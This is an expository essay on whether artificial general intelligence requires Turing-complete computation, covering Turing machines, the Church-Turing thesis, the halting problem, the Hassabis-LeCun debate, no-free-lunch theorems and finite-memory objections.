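# Does Artificial General Intelligence Require Turing-Universal Computation?

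## Turing machines, universality and four claims about intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose mental abilities would be as broad as a person's. A Turing machine is an abstract device that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. Computer scientists use it to define what step-by-step procedures can calculate. Writers on AI often hold that building AGI means reproducing human intelligence as a Turing machine.

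A public quarrel in December 2025 turned on this idea. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist, because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But a general system's architecture, he argued, can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough data, time and memory. Hassabis called both human brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". (Foundation models are the large, broadly trained networks behind today's chatbots and agents.)

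Four separate claims tend to travel together in statements like this:

1. Computability: human intelligence is computable, so some Turing machine could in principle produce everything that human thinking produces.
2. Necessity: a general intelligence must be Turing-complete, meaning able to compute whatever any Turing machine can compute if memory and time are unlimited.
3. Sufficiency: Turing-completeness is enough, so a general intelligence needs the right program and adequate resources but no further kind of computing power.
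4. Model: the Turing machine is the right model of what intelligence is.

The first claim supports the third. If some Turing machine reproduces human thinking, a Turing-complete system with the right program does too. The first claim doesn't support the second, because many computable things, such as a traffic light's behaviour, need far less than a Turing-complete machine. The fourth doesn't follow from the others, since a Turing machine can compute a weather forecast without being a good account of what a storm is.

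People disagree most about the fourth claim. The Noema essay *AI Is Evolving* treats computing as the foundation of intelligence in any form. The computer scientist Peter J. Denning takes the opposite view in his book *Turing's Mistake*. According to *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026), on the Taiwanese site TechNews 科技新報, Denning argues that AI research has long rested on a faulty assumption that Turing made in 1950, and that machines will never master tacit knowledge, the know-how people have but cannot put into words.

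### A person calculating by rule

Turing was trying to settle a question in logic, not to describe intelligence. In 1928 the logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a method that would decide whether any given formula of first-order logic is provable. Turing suspected that no such method exists, and to prove it he needed an exact definition of a method. He based his definition on how people calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that a "computer" was then a person, one of many thousands who did sums by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments.

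Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, imagined a person computing on squared paper and then simplified the picture. A long strip of squares works as well as a page. The set of symbols must be finite, because among infinitely many symbols some would be too alike to tell apart. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number; one has to compare them digit by digit. The person's gaze can shift by no more than a fixed distance at a time. Finally, only finitely many "states of mind" bear on the work, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so close that the person would confuse them.

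"State of mind" is a vague basis for mathematics, and Turing offered a way to avoid it. A person can always stop working, forget the task and resume it later, provided they have a note explaining how to continue. Suppose the person does one step at each sitting and then writes the next note. The note, which is only a string of symbols on paper, then replaces the state of mind.

The machine follows almost by transcription. Each state of mind becomes a state of the machine, and the strip of paper becomes the tape. What happens next depends only on the current state and the symbols in view, so a finite table can list every case. In the modern notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a machine consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state, and a transition function

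δ : Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

The function takes the current state and the symbol under the machine's head, and it gives the symbol to write, the direction to move (left or right) and the next state.

A machine that adds 1 to a binary number needs a single working state, here named "carry":

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
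| carry | 0 | 1 | left | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | left | stop |

Suppose the machine starts on 1011, which is eleven in binary, with its head on the last digit. It reads 1, writes 0 and moves left, leaving 1010 on the tape. It reads another 1, writes 0 and moves left again, leaving 1000. Then it reads 0, writes 1 and stops, leaving 1100, which is twelve. On 111, the machine turns every digit to 0, moves past the left end of the number onto a blank cell and writes 1, giving 1000. The same three rules in the table work for numbers of any length, and only the stretch of tape in use grows.

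### One machine that imitates all the others

The adding machine does one job. Turing next designed a single machine that could do the job of any other, using the other machine's table written as text. In Turing's code, state number *i* becomes the letter D followed by *i* copies of A, and symbol number *j* becomes D followed by *j* copies of C. Let "carry" be state 1, and let the blank, 0 and 1 be symbols 0, 1 and 2. The first rule in the table above then becomes DADCCDCLDA. Turing also replaced each letter with a digit, which turns this rule into the number 3132232431. A whole machine can be written this way as one long number and put on a tape.

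The universal Turing machine starts with such a description on its tape. Next to it, the machine keeps a record of the imitated machine's tape contents, head position and current state. It repeatedly finds the current state and symbol in the record, searches the description for the matching rule, and writes a new copy of the record with the change that the rule prescribes. These steps require only finding, comparing, copying and erasing marks.

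Cooper (2012), in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, regards universality as the main point of Turing's paper, more than the Turing machine itself. A universal machine removes the distinction between a program and its data, so one piece of hardware can do any task that someone supplies a program for. Cooper also points out that Turing's universal machine would be far too inefficient for practical use if run on a real computer.

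A system is Turing-complete, or Turing-universal, if it can compute every function that some Turing machine computes, assuming unlimited memory and time. To prove that a new system is Turing-complete, it is enough to show that it can imitate a universal machine. vinidlidoo's blog post *What It Means to Be Turing Complete (Part 2/3)* counts Excel and even PowerPoint as Turing-complete. Turing machines with several tapes, or with a two-dimensional sheet in place of a tape, compute exactly the same functions as those with a single tape. Claude Shannon proved in 1956 that every Turing machine has an equivalent that uses only two symbols, and another that uses only two states.

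### The Church–Turing thesis

Logicians call a method "effective" if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, and can be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by an effective method. Alonzo Church had independently reached an equivalent thesis using a formalism built on repeated substitution, and Turing proved that his machines and Church's formalism compute the same functions.

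The thesis ties an informal notion to an exact one, and Turing thought that every argument for it was bound to be an appeal to intuition. Still, the evidence is good. Very different definitions keep yielding the same class of functions, and nobody has produced an effective method for a task that Turing machines cannot do. Some logicians believe that the thesis can be proved. Saul Kripke's argument, set out in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, treats a calculation as a deduction from its instructions. If first-order logic can express every such deduction, then Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of each result, and a universal machine can find every formal proof. The argument depends heavily on that assumption about first-order logic, which Turing might well have called another appeal to intuition.

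The Church–Turing thesis is about what people can calculate by following fixed rules. It does not imply the physical Church–Turing thesis, a separate and stronger claim that no physical process can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. The original thesis also does not settle the first of the four claims, because much of what people do with their minds is not calculation by fixed rules.

### A question that no machine decides

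There are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could do this for every program and every input. We could then build a program D that takes the text of a program *p* and runs H to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, D loops for ever; if H outputs no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it must either stop or loop for ever. If D stops, H must have output no, which is wrong. If D loops for ever, H must have output yes, which is also wrong. So H cannot exist.

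Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, find neither the proof nor the term "halting problem" there. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and he proved it undecidable whether a given machine will keep printing digits. Turing's paper does contain all the ideas for the modern result, though, and he used them to show that Hilbert and Ackermann's method cannot exist.

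The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual cases can still be proved. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will show that it does. Showing that a program never stops is harder, and the online textbook OpenDSA gives the Collatz function as an example. The procedure starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Running it will eventually confirm any starting number that reaches 1, but it can confirm that a number never does only if the sequence falls into a loop.

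### Three sizes of memory

Turing machines are the strongest of three classes of machine that differ in how much memory they have. The weakest is the finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can still do useful things with inputs of any length. Galton's *Logic and Computation* describes a machine that reports whether the length of a row of 1s is odd or even, using only two working states that alternate as it moves along the row.

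A finite automaton cannot check whether a row of *a*'s of any length is followed by exactly as many *b*'s. Suppose an automaton with 50 states could. There are 51 possible rows of 0 to 50 *a*'s, so at least two rows of different lengths must leave it in the same state. If it accepts the shorter row followed by the right number of *b*'s, it also wrongly accepts the longer row followed by that same number. The same argument, with longer rows, applies to any finite number of states.

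A machine whose memory is proportional to the length of its input can do this. It goes back and forth over the text, crossing off one *a* and one *b* at a time, and checks that nothing is left over. But no machine of this class can do every computable task. One task beyond them all is to take the description of a machine from the class and decide whether that machine would answer "yes" when given its own description as input. A Turing machine can do this by simulating the machine described. The simulated machine has limited memory and therefore finitely many possible configurations, so it must eventually answer, stop without answering, or repeat a configuration, in which case it will loop forever. Suppose a machine with proportional memory could do the same task. Swapping its "yes" and "no" answers would give another machine of the same class. Given its own description, the swapped machine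 would answer "yes" exactly when it does not answer "yes", which is a contradiction, so no machine of this class can do the task.

Unlike the machines in this middle class, a Turing machine has working space with no limit fixed in advance by the length of the input, though any calculation that finishes uses only a finite amount of tape.

### Computable and tractable

Turing's definition puts no limit on time or tape, so a function counts as computable however long the calculation takes. This makes negative results very strong, because if no Turing machine computes a function, no computer that works like one ever will. Positive results are much weaker, since a computable function may still take too long to compute in practice. For example, one can test whether a formula of simple true-or-false logic holds in every case by writing out a table with a row for each combination of values. With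 100 variables the table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. The test is an effective method, but in this form it is not tractable, meaning that the time and memory it needs do not stay feasible as problems grow.

LeCun and Hassabis were partly addressing different questions on this point. LeCun's evidence that human intelligence is narrow was chess, which people play badly because they cannot search the tree of possible moves fast enough or hold enough of it in memory. This is a limit of tractability, since chess is a finite game and perfect play is therefore computable. Hassabis's reply was about what an architecture could learn with enough time and memory, which is compatible with people being poor at chess. Both can be right, and it remains open whether "general" should refer to what a system can tractably do or to what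 it could learn with enough time and memory.

### What "general intelligence" means

AGI has no agreed definition. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* draws on a 2023 Google DeepMind survey that found several kinds of definition, including some based on consciousness and some on economically valuable work. Three senses of the term matter most for the four claims.

One is human breadth. In October 2026 Hassabis described AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind and expected it within two to three years, as the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Ten months earlier, arguing against LeCun, he had used a different standard, the ability to learn anything computable. Humans have finite brains and short lives, so a system could match all their abilities and still be unable to learn most of what is computable.

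Another sense of AGI emphasizes the ability to learn new tasks, whatever the system can already do. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has said that today's models would probably have passed for AGI seven years ago. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he says they still lack the ability to learn from experience.

The most demanding sense of general intelligence requires success in every environment that a computer program could generate, and some theorists have turned this idea into a formal measure. The Turing machine is already part of this definition, so the necessity claim is nearly true by definition. If the standard is human breadth, the claim needs an argument that something people can do, or can learn to do, is impossible for every machine that is not Turing-complete.

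## The argument that general intelligence needs a Turing-complete machine

If AGI means human breadth, the necessity claim depends on there being something that people can do and no weaker machine could. Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, proposed the ability to work with any algorithm at all. The three researchers, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, were planning a machine that would learn much as a schoolchild does, from a teacher's instructions and a handful of examples. They asked what kind of computing it would need, and their argument has five steps:

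1. People can think about and describe any algorithm, and they can carry it out if they have aids such as pencil and paper.
2. A generally intelligent machine should be able to handle every algorithm that people can handle.
3. A machine whose model of computation is weaker than Turing-complete cannot represent some of these algorithms at a fixed length. It can only memorise particular cases, up to some limit.
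4. Memorising cases is not the same as learning the algorithm.
5. A generally intelligent machine therefore needs a Turing-complete model of computation.

"At a fixed length" means one finite set of rules covers inputs of every size, as the adding machine's three rules do.

Mikolov and colleagues point out that Turing machines are much less efficient than some other Turing-complete systems. They would prefer a machine made of many simple units that work in parallel and grow in number with the task. Their argument supports the claim that general intelligence needs a Turing-complete machine, but not the claim that the Turing machine is the right model of intelligence.

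### Repeating a string of bits

Mikolov and colleagues illustrate the step about memorising with the simple task of reading a sequence of symbols and reproducing it later. Suppose the sequence is a string of *n* bits. After a finite automaton has read the last bit, its current state is its only record of the string. As with the rows of *a*'s and *b*'s, it cannot distinguish two strings that lead to the same state, so it needs a separate state for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings.

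A short program for a machine with a tape does the same job. It writes each bit in the next free cell until the string ends, goes back to the first cell, and reads the bits out in order. The program stays the same for every *n*, and only the amount of tape it uses changes.

| Bits to repeat | States a finite automaton needs, at least | Tape cells the program fills |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
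| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 40 |

An automaton with too few states can't copy strings reliably. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a machine with |S| states fails to copy at least a fraction 1 − |S|/Dᴸ of random strings of length L over an alphabet of D symbols. For 20-bit strings, a machine with half of the necessary 2²⁰ states fails at least half the time, and one with 1,000 states fails at least 99.9% of the time.

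A million states require only 20 bits of memory, because 20 on-off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. The number is a problem only if someone has to list a separate rule for each state, as in a look-up table. A short program with a 20-bit store avoids the list, but it fails when a 21st bit arrives, so the task requires memory that can grow.

Mikolov and colleagues also warn that a careless experiment can fail to distinguish memorising from learning. If the test strings overlap heavily with the training strings, a machine that only stores its training examples will appear to have learned repetition. Testing on strings longer than any in training is a better check.

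Jelassi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two sorts of neural network. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, store a record of every token (a letter, word or piece of a word) in their input, so their working memory grows with the text. Other networks, such as Mamba and the older LSTM, compress their input into a memory of fixed size. The researchers trained both sorts to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. All the models eventually learned to copy strings of the lengths used in training. On longer strings, the accuracy of the fixed-memory networks fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined much more gradually.

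Limited memory doesn't fully explain the failure. As Jelassi and colleagues note, a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A fixed-memory network can therefore fail well before its memory is full, because it has not learned a copying method that works at every length. Mikolov and colleagues had predicted roughly this for machines that memorise.

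The repetition example makes a good case for expandable memory, but not for Turing-completeness. Copying a string takes memory in proportion to its length, and machines weaker than a Turing machine can have that much. A transformer's record of the text grows in the same proportion. Some algorithms need more memory, such as the one that determines how machines with proportional memory respond to their own descriptions. A person with enough paper could carry out that algorithm too, but few people ever have reason to. The argument for Turing-completeness therefore also needs the premise that people can carry out every algorithm, including those nobody uses.

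### A person with pencil and paper

Mikolov and colleagues argue that people are Turing-complete in practical terms because they can describe Turing-complete systems. This is a weak reason, since a textbook also contains such descriptions and computes nothing. A better reason is that anyone who can read and write can follow the simple steps in a universal Turing machine's table. With unlimited paper and patience, and no mistakes, that person could compute whatever a Turing machine can.

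Real people differ from this ideal calculator. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel cited a literacy survey in which 21 to 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, where people cannot do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel was challenging a stronger claim, that everyone can explain whatever the cleverest people can, but the figures also bear on the claim that people can follow any algorithm. However, the survey measured what adults could do on the day of the test, while the argument depends only on what they could learn to do with good teaching.

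A larger difficulty is that a person's Turing-completeness may depend on external supports such as paper. Mikolov and colleagues say it doesn't matter whether unaided human thinking is strictly Turing-complete, because human reasoning with external supports is. But if people may use paper, the machine should be allowed it too. Turing gave his human calculator only finitely many states of mind, so without the paper the calculator is a finite automaton. A finite automaton with suitable rules and a notepad could therefore match a person with pencil and paper.

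The argument therefore shows at most that an intelligent system *and its notes* must together be Turing-complete. It gives no reason to require this of the part that does the thinking. (No actual supply of paper is unlimited, which is a separate problem for people and computers alike.)

### Deutsch on universality

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, reaches a similar position from physics. In "Creative Blocks", which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can emulate, to any level of detail, everything the laws of physics require physical objects to do, and brains are physical objects. A longer version of the essay, quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, adds that this universality was only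 a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the inference to AGI, arguing that mathematics cannot adequately model the systems AGI would have to reproduce. Either way, Deutsch's argument from physics concerns what computers can emulate, so it supports the claim that human intelligence is computable but doesn't show that an intelligent machine must be Turing-complete.

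Deutsch's idea of people as "universal explainers" comes closer to showing it. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes passages from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that respond to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may lie beyond human brains, just as quantum theory lies beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no such aid could supply, then the world is not explicable, an idea he regards as an appeal to the supernatural. On this view, people can explain anything that can be explained, and so could a true AI.

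The second half of the dilemma is weak because a theory that no human could understand might still make sense to some other kind of mind. The world would then be explicable, but not to us. A comment beneath the quoted passages attacks the first half. The commenter says that, with an endless notebook and endless time, they could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, but would be no closer to understanding the result. Paper helps much more with following the steps of a computation than with understanding what it means.

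Deutsch distinguishes the capacity to run an intelligent program, which Turing-completeness gives a machine, from the program itself. In his view ordinary computers already have a universal computational repertoire, yet he wrote in 2012 that the field of AGI had made no progress whatever in sixty years. He thought the field lacked a program that creates new explanations, and that such a program would differ in kind from every other.

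Deutsch also expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. Computing power does have such a threshold. A system either can or cannot imitate a universal Turing machine, and all Turing-complete systems compute the same functions. Adding an unlimited tape to a finite automaton can be enough to make it Turing-complete.

The jump in explanatory ability is a conjecture, as Deutsch acknowledges. He argues that because humans can create explanations and apes cannot, the information for doing so must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. This is one of his reasons for thinking that AGI may need only one more idea. But a small genetic change could also produce more of what was there before, such as a larger brain, so it doesn't prove a difference in kind. Deutsch also infers that chatbots that imitate people better are no closer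 to thinking, which follows only if thinking comes all at once. The threshold in computing power can't settle whether it does, because a spreadsheet and a large AI system may both be past that threshold and still differ enormously in what they achieve.

### Hassabis, LeCun and the cost of being general

By December 2025 the argument had moved from what brains can compute to how well they do it. Hassabis called brains and foundation models "approximate Turing Machines" and accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis was defending only the ability to learn anything computable, given the resources. He answered LeCun's example of chess, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, by saying it is amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

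LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about words, and he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He granted that a trained brain with unlimited paper is Turing-complete. But according to a news report on Webull, he called the brain highly inefficient at most computational problems under real-world constraints.

Each of them had a point. The inefficiency is real, and Turing-completeness doesn't remove it. Turing-completeness is also a poor basis for Hassabis's claim about learning, since Excel is Turing-complete and doesn't learn anything by itself. His claim also requires that brains and foundation models can find the right program from experience as well as run it.

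Two months later LeCun and three colleagues published a fuller reply, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people are general in either of Hassabis's senses. They are more cautious than LeCun had been on X, and call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing-complete. Even if brains are, they argue, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and the best programs are far better.

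Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They argue that complete generality is not feasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results in learning theory.

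### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

A small case shows how the theorem works. Suppose a hidden rule labels each of the eight possible three-bit strings either 0 or 1. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. A learner sees the labels of seven strings and has to guess the eighth. Exactly two rules fit those seven labels, and they disagree about the eighth. If all 256 rules are equally likely, every method of guessing is right half the time. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* compares this to guessing secret die rolls, where knowing some rolls doesn't help you guess the others.

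Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible ways of sorting things into two classes. In another version of the theorem, every learner does badly on some task that a different learner does perfectly.

These theorems do rule out a learner that excels at everything. But their average gives equal weight to every possible rule, and nearly all possible rules are random tables with no pattern to find. A yes-or-no rule for 100-bit strings has a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and almost all such rules have no description much shorter than the table itself. No brain or computer could store a table that large. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, but the same is true of the best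 chess program, so this does not show that people are unusually narrow.

Real-world problems are different because they have structure. Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Random data has almost no structure, since fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets are highly compressible, and data from very different fields share some of the same structure.

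To test this, Goldblum and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, rearranged as pictures. The tables had none of the spatial patterns that such networks exploit, but the networks still learned from them, and the researchers proved guarantees about how well the learning carried over to new cases. Language models also favoured simple number sequences, even before training. One learner with a general preference for simplicity can therefore learn from data in many unrelated fields.

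*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a mathematical counterpart to this finding. It proves that some learners do better than others overall if simple problems are more likely than complex ones. It also describes algorithms that do very well on all structured classification problems. These algorithms are computable only in the limit, meaning that a computer's successive guesses eventually settle on the right answer but nobody can be sure when they have. Practical learners therefore have to approximate them.

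Inefficiency on arbitrary functions is therefore not evidence against generality on structured problems. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* argues that because human intelligence works in the real world, no valid theorem can rule out a machine that works at least as well.

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that if a system divides a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This is a good objection to a machine that must be ready for every task in advance. It has less force against one that learns tasks as they come up, which is what Hassabis described and what Goldfeder and colleagues want to build. They also treat the tasks as separate uses of energy, although what a system learns for one task often helps with another.

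Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure can help, but reply that tasks can also compete for a network's capacity, making it perform worse on them. They cite AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures by concentrating on that one problem, and some large models that send each query to a specialised part of the network. This is decent evidence that specialists get more out of fixed resources. But a single system made of specialised parts can still cover a very wide range of tasks, so having such parts doesn't mean it lacks generality.

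Chess supports the view of Goldfeder and colleagues better than the theorem does. The rules of chess fit on a page, and so does a program that plays perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. Measured by program length, chess is a simple, highly structured problem, but that measure ignores running time, and the perfect program would never finish in practice. So people are weak at some structured problems, and Turing-completeness doesn't help them there. On the other hand, Goldfeder and colleagues also say that writing a program to beat Carlsen is not particularly difficult. If pencil and paper count as part of human ability, it is hard to see why a chess program written by people should not.

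A theorem showing that learning is very hard even across structured problems would be a stronger objection to Hassabis's position. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* considers this possibility after dismissing the usual no-free-lunch results as uninteresting, because nobody needs an intelligence that succeeds in every environment. The closest result from Goldfeder and colleagues is a set of proofs that planning is intractable in the worst case. They acknowledge that planning can still work in practice, and that an agent can avoid the worst cases by restricting the situations it faces.

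## What universality means for a machine with finite memory

Every brain and every computer has finite memory, so it can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. Strictly speaking, each is therefore a finite automaton, which is not Turing-complete. If general intelligence required Turing-completeness in this strict sense, people would not have general intelligence either.

As a finite automaton, a machine with a gigabyte of memory has 2^(8×10⁹) possible states, because each of its 8 × 10⁹ bits can be 0 or 1. In decimal, that number has about 2.4 billion digits. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wrote that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states. He measured a machine's storage capacity by the base-two logarithm of its number of states, and by that measure a gigabyte is about 48,000 times the capacity of the Manchester machine.

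Nobody could write out a table with a row for each of these states, since the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Engineers instead describe the machine by its program, which is shorter and more informative. The three rules of the adding machine explain why 1011 becomes 1100, and they stay the same if the memory is doubled. Doubling the memory squares the number of states, so the automaton would need a new table.

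### Rules plus a store that can grow

Turing saw no theoretical difficulty in a computer with an unlimited store. At any moment the machine has used only a finite part of it, and we can imagine engineers adding more whenever a calculation requires it. A laptop therefore differs from a Turing machine only when it runs out of memory and stops with an error, where the Turing machine would move on to a fresh cell. The standard answer to the finite-memory objection is that universality is a property of a set of rules together with a store that somebody can extend.

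Unlimited memory doesn't make every machine universal. A traffic light with an endless tape would still only change colour, because its rules never read or write the tape. The rules must also be able to reach all the added memory. A program that uses 32-bit addresses can reach about 4.3 billion locations, and it can't use any more memory unless it has another way to reach it, such as asking someone to change a disk. A language model's fixed context window, the text it can attend to at one time, is a similar limit. Turing's machines avoid this problem because their rules move along the tape one square at a time, left or right, without using numbered addresses.

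In *Syntax Evolution*, Casares (2015) applies the same reasoning to people and concludes that they are the only Turing-complete species. This is an idealisation, since no real memory can grow forever. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) cites a cosmological estimate that no observable process could involve more than roughly 10¹²² bits.

### Wells and the world as tape

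If universality depends on a store, we can ask where a person's store is. Many computational theories of mind put it in the head. In Hilary Putnam's version, the sense organs print reports on an inner tape, and the brain computes with those. In *The External Tape Hypothesis*, Andrew Wells (1994) instead treats the brain and nervous system as the finite control of a Turing machine, and selected parts of the surroundings as its tape. Wells thinks this is closer to Turing's original analysis, in which a person works on paper.

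Suppose someone tells a pedestrian to go straight on to the first traffic lights and turn left. The pedestrian walks in a single state, "looking for traffic lights", and passes side roads without leaving it. Reaching the lights triggers a new state and a turn. Wells points out that a Turing machine works the same way when it searches its tape for a particular symbol and then changes direction.

The hypothesis has more trouble explaining thought that uses no external aids, such as planning a journey with one's eyes shut. A Turing machine's control responds only to its current state and the symbol in front of it, which seems to leave no room for such thought. Wells replies first that a brain has so many states that its behaviour can depend on its input in very complex ways and over long periods. He gives the number of states for ten billion on-off neurons as 1.27 × 10³⁰, but the correct figure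 is 2^(10¹⁰), which has about three billion digits and strengthens his reply. He also argues that people build up inner descriptions of sequences of events, which they can then run through without the events. Wells accepts that this second reply weakens the most radical version of his hypothesis, because it places some symbols inside the head.

Turing's later work only partly supports Wells. In 1950 he compared a computer's store to the paper a human calculator writes on, but added that part of the store corresponds to the person's memory if the person does some of the work in their head. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* likewise finds that Turing stopped treating memory as public after the mid-1940s.

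The necessity claim doesn't depend on who is right about this. The brain stores a finite amount either way, so an unlimited tape would have to be outside it. According to *Conjure a sheep out of thin air*, a review in Times Higher Education, Wells treats the mind itself as a finite automaton in a later book.

### A table of every conversation

Turing expected a finite machine to imitate a person well without extending its memory. He forecast that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) could hold a typed conversation well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions.

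In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a much cruder finite machine that could do the same. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Suppose a large team lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue for the full hour whatever the judge types.

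Block held that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that intelligence must therefore depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the inference, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. The machine matters to the necessity claim because it does not need to be universal. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* allows a generous 10²⁰ bits for the exchange that convinces one person that another is conscious. A finite table covers every exchange up to that length, so a finite automaton could give all the right replies.

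One objection is that a proper test would have no fixed length. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. His critic can answer that people would carry on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired, whereas the table would still run out of entries. Block accepts this but notes that the comparison now concerns inner mechanisms, not behaviour alone. The standard answer to the finite-memory objection also relies on inner mechanisms, because it depends on what a machine's rules would do with more memory.

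The main problem with the table is how fast it grows. Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and about 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Each extra sentence multiplies the total by 10¹⁵. A brain has only roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, so people cannot be using such a table to converse.

The table can even appear to learn. If the judge spends ten minutes explaining a new card game, the table includes conversations in which Aunt Bertha then plays it correctly. But the team had to foresee that game and every other game that anyone could explain in ten minutes.

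### Languages in which every program halts

A compact program doesn't need a universal language either. *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposes a programming language in which every program halts. Programs in most languages may loop forever because they can call themselves without restriction, but a program in Turner's language can call itself only on a smaller part of its input. For example, a program that finds the factorial of 5 multiplies 5 by the factorial of 4, which requires the factorial of 3, and so on down to 0, where it stops.

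Programmers lose surprisingly little under this restriction. A result of Kurt Gödel's implies that such a language can express every function that can be proved always to halt using first-order logic and the usual axioms of arithmetic, including the enormously fast-growing Ackermann function. Turner found that about 80% of the algorithms programmers ordinarily write already obey the rule, and he conjectured that the rest can be rewritten to obey it and run just as efficiently. A crude method that works for any algorithm with a known limit on its running time is to add a counter that starts at the limit and goes down by one at each step. Programmers can even write an operating system, which should never stop, by treating it as an endless stream of responses, each of which takes finitely many steps.

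What such a language cannot express is its own interpreter, a program that can run any program in the language. Suppose it could. Number all the programs, and let eval(*p*, *n*) be the result of running program *p* on the number *n*. We could then write another program in the language:

evil(*n*) = eval(*n*, *n*) + 1

This program has a number too, say *e*. Running it on its own number gives evil(*e*) = eval(*e*, *e*) + 1 = evil(*e*) + 1. No number is one more than itself, so the language cannot contain eval. A Turing-complete language can contain eval without contradiction because evil(*e*) never halts and so has no value.

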